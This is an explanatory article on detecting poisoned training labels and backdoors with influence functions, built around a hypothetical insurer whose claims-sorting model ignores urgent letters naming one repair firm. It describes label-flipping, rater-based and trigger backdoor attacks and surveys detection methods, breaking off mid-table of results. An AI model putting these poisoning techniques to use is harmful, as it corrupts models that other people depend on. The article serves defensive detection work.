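# Detecting poisoned training labels with influence functions when the affected party cannot see the training history

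## Poisoned labels, influence scores and the training record

Influence functions are a statistical method for estimating how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. Security researchers use them to look for labels that an attacker falsified. The method scores only the examples that an investigator can supply, but many people harmed by a poisoned model don't have the training examples and know little about how the model was trained.

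Suppose an insurer licenses a model from a software supplier to sort incoming claims letters into urgent and routine. The insurer took no part in the training. The sorting works well for months, until a claims handler notices that the model always marks letters naming one repair firm as routine, including one about a car whose brakes failed after the repair. When the handler deletes the firm's name from that letter and resubmits it, the model marks it urgent. The insurer suspects that someone falsified labels in the training data. It has the letter and the model's answer, and it can submit more letters.

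### Labels, loss and influence scores

A label is the answer a model is trained to give for an example. In the insurer's case, each example is a letter and its label is "urgent" or "routine". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines supervised learning as learning to predict explicit labels or output values, which people often supply. Developers who tune a chatbot also collect preference labels, which are judgements that one response is better than another, or a user's thumbs up or down.

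The loss measures how far the model's output is from the label. A common version is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the label, so the loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training lowers the average loss by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. The training software works out which way to adjust them by computing the gradient, a list of how steeply the loss would rise or fall with a small change in each weight. It computes gradients from false labels in the same way as from true ones, so a false label shifts the weights toward predicting that label.

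A poisoned label is a training label that someone deliberately set wrong to change what the model learns. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "label flipping" for attacks in which the attacker can change only the labels. They class it under data poisoning, which covers any attack through control of part of the training data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also describes attackers who tamper with the inputs and leave the labels correct. These attacks are harder to spot by eye, since a person who checks the label against the example may find nothing wrong.

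The number of labels an attacker must corrupt depends on the aim. Ruining a model's overall performance by flipping labels may take a large share of the training data, according to Vassilev and colleagues, and the damage usually shows in ordinary accuracy figures. Changing the answer on a few chosen inputs takes fewer labels. An attacker who controls the labelling can teach the model the wanted label by inserting several examples that carry it. The supplier's routine tests could miss such an attack, because the model still sorts nearly all letters correctly.

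A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2017 demonstration in which Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The resulting classifier assigned that class to any image with the patch. The repair firm's name may be a trigger in the insurer's model. The attacker could have planted this backdoor without altering the letters, since Zhao and colleagues list a method that changes only the labels.

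The model's behaviour could also have an innocent explanation. Perhaps nearly every training letter that named the firm really was routine, and the model relied too heavily on that pattern. Behaviour alone may not show whether the labels were poisoned. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features in the data unless one makes further assumptions about the attack. Confirming or ruling out poisoning requires someone to check the training labels.

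An influence score estimates how the loss on a target case would change if the trainer had left out one training example. The target case is the input on which the model misbehaves, here the letter about the brakes. The model labels it "routine" when the correct label is "urgent", so the loss is high. If leaving out a training letter would sharply reduce that loss, that training letter helped cause the failure, and someone should read it and check its label.

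The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without the letter, and repeat this for each of the others. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, say such retraining methods take a lot of computation and are hard to scale. Influence functions replace the retraining with a calculation on gradients. Roughly, if a training example and the target case pull the model's weights in opposite directions, training on the example made the model do worse on the target case. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which presents a defence for models that summarise text, states the same idea in reverse, as the change in loss when a training example counts for slightly more. Reducing how much the example counts to zero gives the effect of removing it.

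The calculation in that defence also requires a lot of data. The defender first trains a summarisation model on the whole suspect corpus, then averages each training example's influence over 1,000 clean documents, and keeps the 20% with the largest scores for a further check of their meaning. Most of those examples could be unpoisoned, because a large score means that an example strongly affected the model's output, which unpoisoned examples can also do.

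Self-influence, a variant that needs no target case, measures how much training on an example lowers the loss on that same example. A mislabelled example tends to score high because little else in the training data supports its label. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) tested this by randomly changing 10% of a training set's labels to wrong ones, retraining the model and ranking all the examples by self-influence. It reported that the ranking was effective at picking out mislabelled examples for people to inspect. Random errors are probably easier to find than an attacker's false labels, though, because labels that are all wrong in the same way can support one another, which lowers each example's score.

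A wrong-looking label also doesn't establish that anybody lied. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found systematic inconsistency in the ratings in two datasets of human feedback. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The paper attributes the inconsistency to people answering without settled opinions or reading the same question differently, with no attacker involved. To call a label poisoned, an investigator therefore needs evidence about whoever set it, such as what else that person labelled and whether the errors favour someone.

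### Two kinds of affected party

The affected party is whoever the poisoned model harms, which can be a user, a company that deploys it, or the trainer (the organisation that trained it). Influence scores are more useful to some of these parties than to others.

A trainer may have every example and label without having seen how the labels were produced. It can compute influence scores because it has the data and the model, but it must then decide whether a cluster of suspicious labels came from an attack, a misunderstood instruction or a temporary lapse in quality at a contractor. If it recorded who supplied each label, it can look for a common source. Without that record, it can still correct the labels it believes are wrong, but it may never learn where they came from.

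A deployer or user who holds no training examples is stopped at a much earlier step, because influence functions can only rank the examples they are given and cannot recover missing ones. The insurer can describe the target case perfectly but has no training examples to score against it.

Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish model developers from "external attributors", outsiders who want to know which data shaped a model's output. They vary how much the outsider knows about the model, from everything to nothing, but always assume the outsider has the full training set. They argue that missing data would break the definition of the task more severely than missing knowledge of the model does. They give two reasons for this assumption. Developers often disclose training sets for transparency or compliance, with new laws adding pressure, and many services let customers use their own data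 for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a narrower task).

Disclosure rules do not help the insurer much. The EU's AI Act, which Zhang and colleagues cite, requires providers of general-purpose models to publish detailed summaries of their training data, but nobody can compute an influence score from a summary. Developers currently disclose even less. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 large developers on five questions about their data, covering its size, languages and subject areas, whether any third party has direct access to it, and whether outsiders could replicate it. The average score was 15%. Eight companies scored zero, and only IBM scored 100%.

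Fine-tuning is the better argument, but it would give the insurer only part of the training record. If the insurer had fine-tuned the supplier's model on 5,000 of its own old letters, it could score those letters as a trainer could, but it still couldn't score the data the supplier had used earlier. If the poisoned label were in the supplier's data, the insurer's ranking would still put one of its own letters first, and the insurer might spend weeks investigating a letter that isn't poisoned.

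### How labels arrive unseen

Zhao and colleagues note that poison can enter through open datasets, web scraping and outside data vendors, and that the volume of data makes it impractical to inspect every example. Labels can reach a model by five main routes without the trainer seeing anyone make them.

- Paid raters grade or compare outputs, often through brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier, which Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes as middlemen between specialist workers and AI companies.
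- Users vote on answers, and Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, show that one ordinary user's votes can change a model for everybody.
- Another model writes the labels, for instance by ranking outputs in place of people or by captioning images, and Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, point to earlier work in which a poisoned captioning model passes its errors on to the image generators that learn from it.
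- Devices train a model jointly, in what engineers call federated learning, and each sends the others' coordinator its changes to the model while its examples and labels stay at home.
- Outside services label data for many customers at once, as when developers of malware detectors take their labels from antivirus products, a practice that Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, show attackers can turn against those developers.

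In chatbot training, researchers worry most about the paid rater. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes arguably the most realistic attacker as a malicious rater who can change the preference label but not the prompt or the two responses. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their own work assumes an attacker has access to the rating workforce, and that they cannot verify this assumption. They also describe the usual controls, in which platforms insert test items with known answers and keep a trust score for each rater. A rater who answered honestly about everything except one repair firm could presumably keep a good score.

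Press reports suggest that a trainer may control this work only loosely. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported for the technology site 404 Media that multiple OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for using AI tools to do the work. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which relays the story, adds that some projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, and that reviewers are instructed to avoid AI-detection software as unreliable and to judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work. In such cases, a trainer's files may name a human rater as the label source (the person or system that supplied the label) when a language model did the judging.

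Another contractor, who had worked for several firms, told 404 Media that they sometimes chose at random and sometimes picked the worst output on purpose. This is one anonymous account, and the contractor doubted that it made much difference. Picking the worst output is deliberate mislabelling, but whether it counts as poisoning depends on the motive, which the account leaves unclear. Neither report contains evidence of an organised attack.

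Joint training blurs the division between trainers and deployers. The organisation that runs the central server would ordinarily count as the trainer, but it holds no examples, so it is about as poorly placed as the insurer to compute influence scores. Researchers disagree about how exposed it is to poisoning. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of the field, lists label flipping and backdoors among the most widely discussed attacks on jointly trained systems. It also cites work finding that poisoning with false labels can be substantially ineffective against them, because combining many devices' contributions may dilute the poison.

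### The parts of the training record

The training record consists of the examples, their labels and label sources, the training settings and the checkpoints, as far as anyone kept them. The settings include the model's architecture (its basic design), its size and the details of the training procedure. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the trainer saved partway through training. The final weights and query access (the ability to send the model inputs and read its outputs) also matter to an investigation, but they are not part of the record.

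| Part | Who usually holds it | Which step needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | The trainer; the separate devices in joint training; a deployer only for its own fine-tuning data | Computing any influence score, and reading what the scores flag |
| Labels | Whoever holds the examples | Computing the scores, then checking and correcting suspect labels |
| Label sources | Split between the trainer and its brokers or services, often incomplete | Tracing flagged labels to one rater, account or service, and judging intent |
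| Training settings | The trainer; outsiders sometimes know part | Retraining to test a suspicion, or training a proxy model (a substitute for a model whose weights are unavailable) |
| Checkpoints | The trainer, if it saved them | Scoring methods that follow an example's effect through the course of training |
| Final weights | The trainer; everyone, if it published them | Computing gradients on the real model, and inspecting or repairing it |
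| Query access | The trainer, deployers and most users | Finding the target case, and testing possible triggers |

Outsiders can most often fill in the lower rows. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues assessed, five had published the weights of their flagship models, but only IBM had released code for training its model as well as running it. An insurer using published weights could compute the gradient for its brake letter right away, but it would still lack the training letters to compare it with.

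Public disclosure is an imperfect guide to what a trainer has in its files, and a deployer with a good contract might obtain more than the public does. But even a perfect score on the index would leave the label-source row nearly empty. Companies answering the index list their five largest sources of new human-made data and the instructions they gave the workers, which might identify a broker. Identifying which of the broker's raters marked the repair firm's letters "routine" requires a record for each label, and if neither the trainer nor the broker made one at the time, it may be impossible to reconstruct.

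## Computing influence scores for suspect labels

Statisticians developed the calculation behind influence scores in the 1970s, mostly to measure how much a simple fitted model depended on single data points. Koh and Liang brought it into modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

One of Koh and Liang's demonstrations starts from a single wrong prediction, as the insurer would. They trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital, after deleting most of the children from the data. Only four children remained, and three of them had returned. The model then made wrong predictions for many other children. They took one of these children as the target case and scored every training record. The four children in the training data were all correctly labeled, yet their records were 30 to 40 times as influential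 as the next most influential record. Removing any of the three who returned would have lowered the loss on the target case, and removing the fourth would have raised it.

### Deriving the score

Write $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on an example $z$ when the model has weights $\theta$. Suppose that training has found the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise $R(\theta)$, the average loss over all $n$ training examples. To remove one example $z$ gradually, add a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of its loss to the quantity that training minimises:

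$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon=\arg\min_\theta\; R(\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)$$

Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the original model. Setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$ cancels the example's share of the average, which is the same as leaving it out. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every $\varepsilon$

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon)=0$$

When $\varepsilon$ moves away from zero, the weights have to move as well to keep this equation true. The implicit function theorem, a standard result in calculus, guarantees that they move smoothly, provided one can invert the Hessian $H$. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the average loss, and it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Differentiating the equation at $\varepsilon=0$ gives

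$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Multiplying this rate by $-1/n$ estimates how the weights would change if the trainer removed $z$. Multiplying again by the gradient of the target case turns the change in weights into a change in loss:

$$\text{score}(z)=\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{target}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

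A negative score means that removing $z$ would lower the loss on the target case. If the investigator pairs the target case with its correct answer, a poisoned label that caused the failure should therefore have a negative score. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other examples. An example moves the weights a long way if it pulls them in a direction that the rest of the data hardly constrains.

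The suspect label affects the influence score through the last factor, the example's own gradient. In logistic regression, a classifier that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, the size of that gradient is proportional to one minus the probability the model gives the label, and its sign depends on the label. Suppose such a model gives "routine" a probability of 0.95 for some training letter. The factor is 0.05 if the letter is labelled "routine" and 0.95 if it is labelled "urgent", so the "urgent" label makes the gradient 19 times as large and reverses its sign. This helps detect a false label when the model still gives that label a low probability. A large network may instead have memorised the false label and give it a probability close to one, in which case the gradient at the final weights is nearly zero, and so is the score.

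### Five records worked in full

The calculation can be shown in full for a model with one weight, $y=wx$, trained on five records: (−2, −1), (−1, −1), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (2, −1), the last of which has a falsified label. The loss on each record is half the squared error. Least squares sets $w$ to the sum of the products $xy$ divided by the sum of the squares $x^2$, which is 4/14, or about 0.286. The target case has an input of 2 and a correct output of 1. The model predicts 0.571, which gives a loss of 0.092.

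The gradient of a record is its error times its input, $(wx-y)x$. For the target case, this is (0.571 − 1) × 2 = −0.857, and for the false record it is (0.571 + 1) × 2 = 3.143. The second derivatives of the five losses sum to 14. Using this sum instead of the average absorbs the factor $1/n$, and *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) uses the same convention. The score of the false record is −0.857 × 3.143 / 14 = −0.192.

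| Record | Gradient | Estimated change in target loss on removal | True change after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −1) | −0.857 | +0.052 | +0.088 |
| (−1, −1) | −0.714 | +0.044 | +0.053 |
| (1, 1) | −0.714 | +0.044 | +0.053 |
| (2, 1) | −0.857 | +0.052 | +0.088 |
| (2, −1), falsified | +3.143 | −0.192 | −0.072 |

The scores rank all five records correctly, and only the false record has a negative score. The sizes of the scores are wrong, though, and −0.192 is impossible because a loss of 0.092 can't fall by more than 0.092.

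The formula makes two errors that partly offset each other. First, it underestimates the change in the weight, predicting a rise of 0.224 when refitting without the false record raises $w$ by 0.314, to 0.6. The false record supplied 4 of the 14 units of curvature, and the formula still counts them after the record is removed. Rubinstein and Hopkins correct for this by dividing by one minus the record's share of the curvature, here 10/14, which gives exactly 0.314. Second, the formula treats the target loss as a straight line, but the real loss reaches zero at $w=0.5$ and then rises again. Correcting only the weight would make the estimate worse, at −0.269. To get −0.072, the investigator must also put the corrected weight back into the model and recompute the loss.

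The same method can estimate the effect of correcting a label instead of deleting the record. Koh and Liang do this by subtracting the gradient under one label from the gradient under the other. Changing the false −1 to 1 changes the gradient by 4, so the estimated rise in $w$ is 4/14. This estimate is exact because labels don't affect the curvature in least squares. The target loss falls by 0.082, slightly more than it would after deletion.

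In a model with one weight, the inverse Hessian divides every score by the same 14, so the order of the list doesn't change. With more weights, it can change the order. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell handwritten ones from sevens. When they left the Hessian out of the influence formula, every training image of the target's own digit looked helpful and every image of the other digit looked harmful. With the full formula, many of the harmful images had the same label as the target.

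### The assumptions, and which ones networks break

The derivation holds under four conditions:

- Training has reached the minimum, so the gradient of the average loss is zero.
- The loss has second derivatives everywhere.
- The loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, so that the Hessian has an inverse and retraining always ends in the same place.
- The change is small enough for a straight-line estimate.

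The five-record example meets the first three conditions and fails the last, because one record is a fifth of the data. Neural networks tend to meet the last condition, since one example among millions is a small change, but fail the others. Their loss has many low points, and some directions are flat or curve downwards. Trainers usually stop before reaching any minimum, to save computation or to avoid overfitting. Many networks also contain units with a kink in their response, where no second derivative exists. The kinks seem to be a fairly mild problem. Koh and Liang tested a different kind of classifier whose loss has such a kink, and the formula badly overestimated the effect of removing examples. After they replaced the kink with a smooth curve for the calculation, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the results of retraining.

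The other violations cause larger errors. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) removed 20 random training examples one at a time from several networks, retrained each network from its original starting weights, and compared the actual changes in loss with the estimates. The correlations between the two ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 for five image classifiers trained on handwritten digits. Most of the mismatch came from non-convexity, incomplete training and a stabilising term that practitioners add to the Hessian. The straight-line approximation and errors in solving the equations contributed much less.

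Bae and colleagues conclude that the scores instead estimate what would happen if someone pushed the finished model away from one example while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to where they were. The estimates matched the actual results well, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 for the same five networks. They argue that this is good enough for finding mislabelled examples, which seems plausible, since an investigator mainly needs to know which labels the finished model depends on. It is weaker support for a claim about what the model would have done if the label had never existed.

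Koh and Liang had reported a much better match with retraining, a correlation of 0.86 for a network that had not converged. But the network had only 2,616 weights, they looked at the 100 most influential examples instead of random ones, and they retrained from the existing weights rather than from scratch.

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) derives the formula without assuming convexity or complete training. The result has an extra term that combines the example's own curvature with the parameter movement that more training on the full data would cause. Standard methods omit this term on the argument that it is small when training has nearly converged.

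The small-change condition matters most for poisoning, because attackers rarely stop at one label. The usual estimate for a group is the sum of its members' scores, which ignores how each member masks the effect of removing the others. In the five-record example, the formula captures 71% of the true change in the weight. When a second copy of the false record is added and both are removed, it captures 56%. Bae and colleagues also saw the straight-line error rise sharply as they removed more data. Underestimating every group equally would not change their ranking, but Rubinstein and Hopkins found a dataset of cat and dog images in which the estimates also ranked the groups in the wrong order.

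### Methods for large models

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, which is too large to store or invert. Practical methods differ mainly in how they avoid working with the full matrix.

Koh and Liang do not store the full Hessian. They only multiply it by vectors, and each multiplication takes about as much computation as one gradient per example. They use these products to compute $H^{-1}$ times the target gradient once, then multiply the result by each training gradient. One way to compute the inverse product is conjugate gradient, which treats the inversion as a minimisation problem and improves its answer iteratively, passing through all the training data at each step.

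LiSSA, the faster alternative, estimates the product using a sample of the data at each step. It starts from the target gradient $v$ and repeats $r_j=v+(I-\alpha H)\,r_{j-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. In the five-record example, with $v=1$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the sequence runs 1, 1.3, 1.39, 1.417 and approaches 1.429. Multiplying that limit by $\alpha$ gives 1/14. With $\alpha=0.2$, the sequence runs 1, −0.8, 2.44, −3.39 and does not converge. For a classifier with 7,840 weights and 55,000 training images, Koh and Liang got accurate results from ten runs of 5,000 steps each. Large networks can also need thousands of steps, and each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient.

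EK-FAC replaces the repeated steps with a compact approximation of the curvature. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied it to language models with up to 52 billion weights. EK-FAC treats the layers as independent, so each layer has its own block of the Hessian. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that block would have a trillion entries. EK-FAC replaces it with two tables of a million entries each, one recording how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs do. These tables give the main directions of curvature. EK-FAC then measures the spread of the gradients along each direction and uses those measurements instead of the cruder values the tables imply. Inverting the result requires only dividing by one number per direction.

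To measure curvature, Grosse and colleagues draw labels from the model's own predictions instead of using the training labels. A poisoned label therefore affects its example's gradient but does not directly affect the curvature estimate. Computing a gradient for every text in the training data would take as much computation as training the model, so the researchers either shortlist 10,000 texts that share words with the target case or compress the target gradients so that they can handle many target cases in one pass through the data. A shortlist by shared words would suit a trigger such as the repair firm's name, but it would miss poisoned examples worded differently.

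*DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method of the same name that suits fine-tuning. The method builds the curvature from the training gradients, including those from any poisoned labels. It inverts each example's contribution and then averages the inverses, whereas the exact calculation averages the contributions first and then inverts the average. The two results are not equal, but each example's inverse can be computed with a simple formula. For the insurer's 5,000 letters and a layer with 10,000 trainable weights, the exact calculation takes about 30,000 times as many steps as DataInf, by the paper's operation counts.

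The error bound in *DataInf* grows with the square of the layer's size, so the paper recommends its method for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains small added tables of weights. The defence for summarisation models in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* uses DataInf and computes influence scores for models with 400 million weights in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

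*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) goes back to logistic regression, where the formula works well. It approximates the network as a linear model whose inputs are the network's own gradients, and shrinks those gradients by multiplying them by a table of random numbers, which roughly preserves how they line up with one another. It then applies a formula much like the one above, in which the label again appears as one minus the probability of the correct class. Because training the same network twice can give different behaviour, it averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data, then sets small scores to zero. This requires the training procedure as well as the data. A trainer unwilling to train more models can use checkpoints from one run instead.

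TracIn, from Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, drops the Hessian and follows the training run. One training step on an example moves the weights against its gradient, by an amount that depends on the learning rate $\eta$. To a first approximation, that step lowers the target loss by

$$\eta\,\nabla L(z_{\text{target}},\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

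A positive product means the step helped with the target case, and a negative one means it hurt. Following every step would take too much computation, so in practice one adds up these products over the saved checkpoints. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) states the underlying assumption that training visits each example once between checkpoints. The estimate may become less accurate with few checkpoints, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out. One advantage of the checkpoint version is that it gives identical examples the same score, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes. Under the step-by-step version, their scores can differ just because they were used at different points in training.

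Earlier checkpoints can also provide evidence that is missing from the final weights. If a network memorised a poisoned label halfway through training, the label's gradient may be large at an early checkpoint and negligible at the end. In the five-record model, the false record instead stands out more at the end, because a single weight can't fit both labels for an input of 2. At $w=0$, the false record has a gradient product of −4 with the target case, and the true record (2, 1) has +4. By the end of training, these are −2.69 and +0.73.

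| Method | How it deals with the Hessian | What it needs besides examples and labels |
|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient, LiSSA | Repeated multiplication, never stored | Final weights |
| EK-FAC | Two small tables per layer | Final weights |
| DataInf | Averages many simple inverses | Final weights, preferably from LoRA fine-tuning |
| TRAK | Uses shrunken gradients | The training procedure and settings, or several checkpoints |
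| TracIn | Leaves it out | Checkpoints and learning rates |

Many practitioners apply TracIn to the last checkpoint alone, which reduces it to a single product of gradients and removes the need for a training history. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* cites a known weakness of such products, which is that some unusual examples have very large gradients and so appear influential for everything.

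### Choices that change the ranking

The investigator has to choose the target case's label as well as its input. For the insurer's brake letter, the label should be "urgent", the correct answer. If the investigator instead uses "routine", the model's actual output, the scores measure how much each example supports the mistake, and the poisoned examples should have positive scores. In the five-record example, giving the target case the label −1 changes the false record's score from −0.192 to +0.706 and makes the other four scores negative. Either label works if the investigator interprets the signs accordingly.

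A target case that the model already answers correctly and confidently is a poor starting point because its gradient is close to zero, and so are all its scores. It can still be useful as a comparison. If the same training letters rank highest for the brake letter with and without the firm's name, they probably matter to letters about brakes in general. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) turns this kind of comparison into a detection method by altering the target image and its label and looking for training examples whose scores collapse.

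Averaging over many target cases makes the scores less noisy but can hide a narrow attack. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* uses 1,000 clean documents, which is reasonable for poison that affects summaries in general. Scores from a thousand ordinary claims letters would be of little use for finding a backdoor that only one firm's name triggers.

Damping is the stabilising term mentioned above, a small positive number $\lambda$ that the investigator adds to the curvature in every direction. According to Wei and colleagues, it must be larger than the size of the most negative curvature. Without damping, a direction with curvature 0.0001 multiplies a gradient by 10,000, and a few such directions can determine the entire ranking. Damping of 0.01 cuts the multiplier to about 99 and barely affects a direction with curvature 1. Too much damping overwhelms the Hessian and turns the scores into plain products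 of gradients. Kwon and colleagues set the damping for each layer at a tenth of the average squared gradient entry. The investigator can check the chosen value by repeating the calculation with ten times more and ten times less damping. If the top-ranked examples differ each time, the ranking depends more on the damping than on the data.

Scoring only some of the layers saves computation but may miss relevant examples. Grosse and colleagues score only the layers that process each word's representation separately and ignore the attention layers, which combine information across words. They found influence spread about evenly over the depth of the network, but scores from the top and bottom layers tended to be highest for texts with similar wording, and scores from the middle layers for texts with related ideas. A list full of examples that merely share words with the target case would normally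 suggest a bad choice of layers, but when the suspected trigger is a name, those may be the examples the investigator is looking for. EK-FAC scores are sums over layers, so the investigator can inspect each layer's contribution before deciding which layers to use.

Sign conventions cause the most avoidable mistakes. Koh and Liang's basic formula measures the effect of giving an example more weight, so harmful examples get positive scores, whereas the removal score used here makes them negative. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) gives a positive score to examples whose removal would make the model less confident in its own prediction, whether or not that prediction is right. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* ranks examples by the absolute value of their scores, which avoids the sign problem but mixes examples that helped with examples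 that hurt.

An investigator who gets the sign backwards will send reviewers the most helpful letters in the training data, all correctly labelled, and may conclude that there was no tampering. The investigator can check the sign by scoring the target case, with its correct label, as though it were a training example. Removing an example should not improve the model's answer on that example, so this score must be positive under the removal convention.

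## Testing and removing the labels that score highest

A trainer that holds the full training record can test an influence ranking by removing the highest-scoring examples, retraining the model and trying the attack again. Other affected parties have less information, so the trainer's results are roughly the best that anyone can expect. In experiments where researchers planted the poison, removing the highest-scoring examples often stopped the attack, but most of the removed examples were usually unpoisoned.

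Researchers report three metrics for these experiments. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the method flags. The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

### Why poisoned examples hide one another

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, planted 50 poisoned images, each with a trigger and the attacker's label, in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They trained models on random subsets of the data and recorded how strongly each model favoured the attacker's label for a test image with the trigger. Leaving out up to half of the data did not change the result, evidently because the roughly 25 poisoned images in a half-sized subset were enough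 for the attack to work fully.

Removing one poisoned image from the full set therefore changes almost nothing, so its true influence is close to zero. A better approximation of the Hessian wouldn't help, because even exact retraining without that image would show almost no effect, and random differences between training runs would obscure it. Influence rankings still sometimes find such images. This may be because the scores, as Bae and colleagues found, reflect the finished model's dependence on an example more than the result of retraining without it.

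Suppose an attacker falsified 20 of the claims letters and any five of them are enough to plant the backdoor. Removing one letter leaves 19, and the attack works as before. Now suppose the trainer builds random subsets that keep each letter with probability 0.2. A particular false letter decides the outcome when exactly four of the other 19 are present, which happens with probability

$$\binom{19}{4}\,0.2^{4}\,0.8^{15}\approx 0.22$$

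If the subsets keep each letter with probability 0.5, the figure falls to 0.007. Small subsets can reveal false labels that go undetected in the full dataset.

Lin and colleagues build their method on this. They define an example's average marginal effect as

$$\text{AME}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[U(S\cup\{z\})-U(S)\big]$$

where $S$ is a random subset without $z$, drawn so that subsets of many sizes appear, and $U$ is the model's score for the wrong answer after training on that subset. Training a fresh pair of models for every example would be hopeless. They instead train one collection of subset models and fit a regression that predicts each model's behaviour from the list of examples it was trained on. The regression assumes that only a few examples matter and sets the coefficients of most others to zero. To limit false alarms, they add a dummy variable for each example, which had no effect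 on training, and flag an example only if its coefficient clearly beats the dummy's.

With 50 poisoned images, the method reached 96.9% precision and 54.4% recall. By the paper's formula, this required training about 12,500 models from scratch. Fine-tuning the finished model on each subset instead raised recall to 87.1% and took about 18,700 shorter runs. Few trainers could do this much training for a large language model.

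The trainer needs far fewer models to test label sources than to test single labels. Lin and colleagues used 252,015 handwritten characters from 3,578 people and flipped labels for ten of them. They trained about 1,900 models, including or excluding each person's characters as a block. Everyone the method flagged was a poisoned source, and it found 78.9% of the poisoned sources on average. A supplier with 40 raters would need far fewer models than that, if it had recorded who labelled what.

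### Changing the target case and watching the scores fall

The Δ-Influence method of Li and colleagues needs only one trained model and one target case. The trainer pairs the misclassified input with the wrong answer the model gave, and uses EK-FAC to score how strongly each training example supports that answer. It then alters the target case several times. Each alteration gives the image a random new label and applies an ordinary edit, such as a blur, a rotation or a change of colours. For each training example $z$ and alteration $j$, the trainer computes

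$$\Delta_j(z)=\text{support}(z,\ \text{altered target}_j)-\text{support}(z,\ \text{original target})$$

A poisoned example supports the wrong answer because the model has linked the trigger to the attacker's label. Breaking that link should sharply reduce the example's support, whereas a clean example's support should change little or move in either direction. The trainer flags an example if its support falls past a threshold under all the alterations, or all but a few (usually one). Many clean examples show such a fall under one alteration, but fewer do under nearly all of them.

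In the five-record example, changing the target case's label from −1 to 1 lowers the false record's support by 0.898 and raises support from the other four records by 0.20 to 0.25. Support is positive here when an example favours the wrong answer. The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, so using it would reverse the direction of these changes.

Li and colleagues tested the method against three attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. BadNet is the patch-and-relabel attack by Gu and colleagues described earlier. The frequency trigger also changes the label but spreads a faint pattern over the whole image. Witches' Brew alters images imperceptibly and leaves their labels correct, so checking the labels can't expose it. Each attack poisoned 500 images in CIFAR-10. In CIFAR-100, BadNet needed 350 and the other two used 125 each.

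| Dataset and attack | EK-FAC: precision / recall | TRAK: precision / recall | Δ-Influence: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frequency trigger | 2.9% / 100% | 1.4% / 70.6% | 13.3% / 100% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 0.8% / 17.4% | 1.0% / 49.8% | 3.3% / 19.4% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNet | 2.8% / 67.1% | 1.9% / 93.6% | 17.6% / 99.1% |
| CIFAR-100, frequency trigger | 0.9% / 96.8% | 0.5% / 96.8% | 2.9% / 100% |
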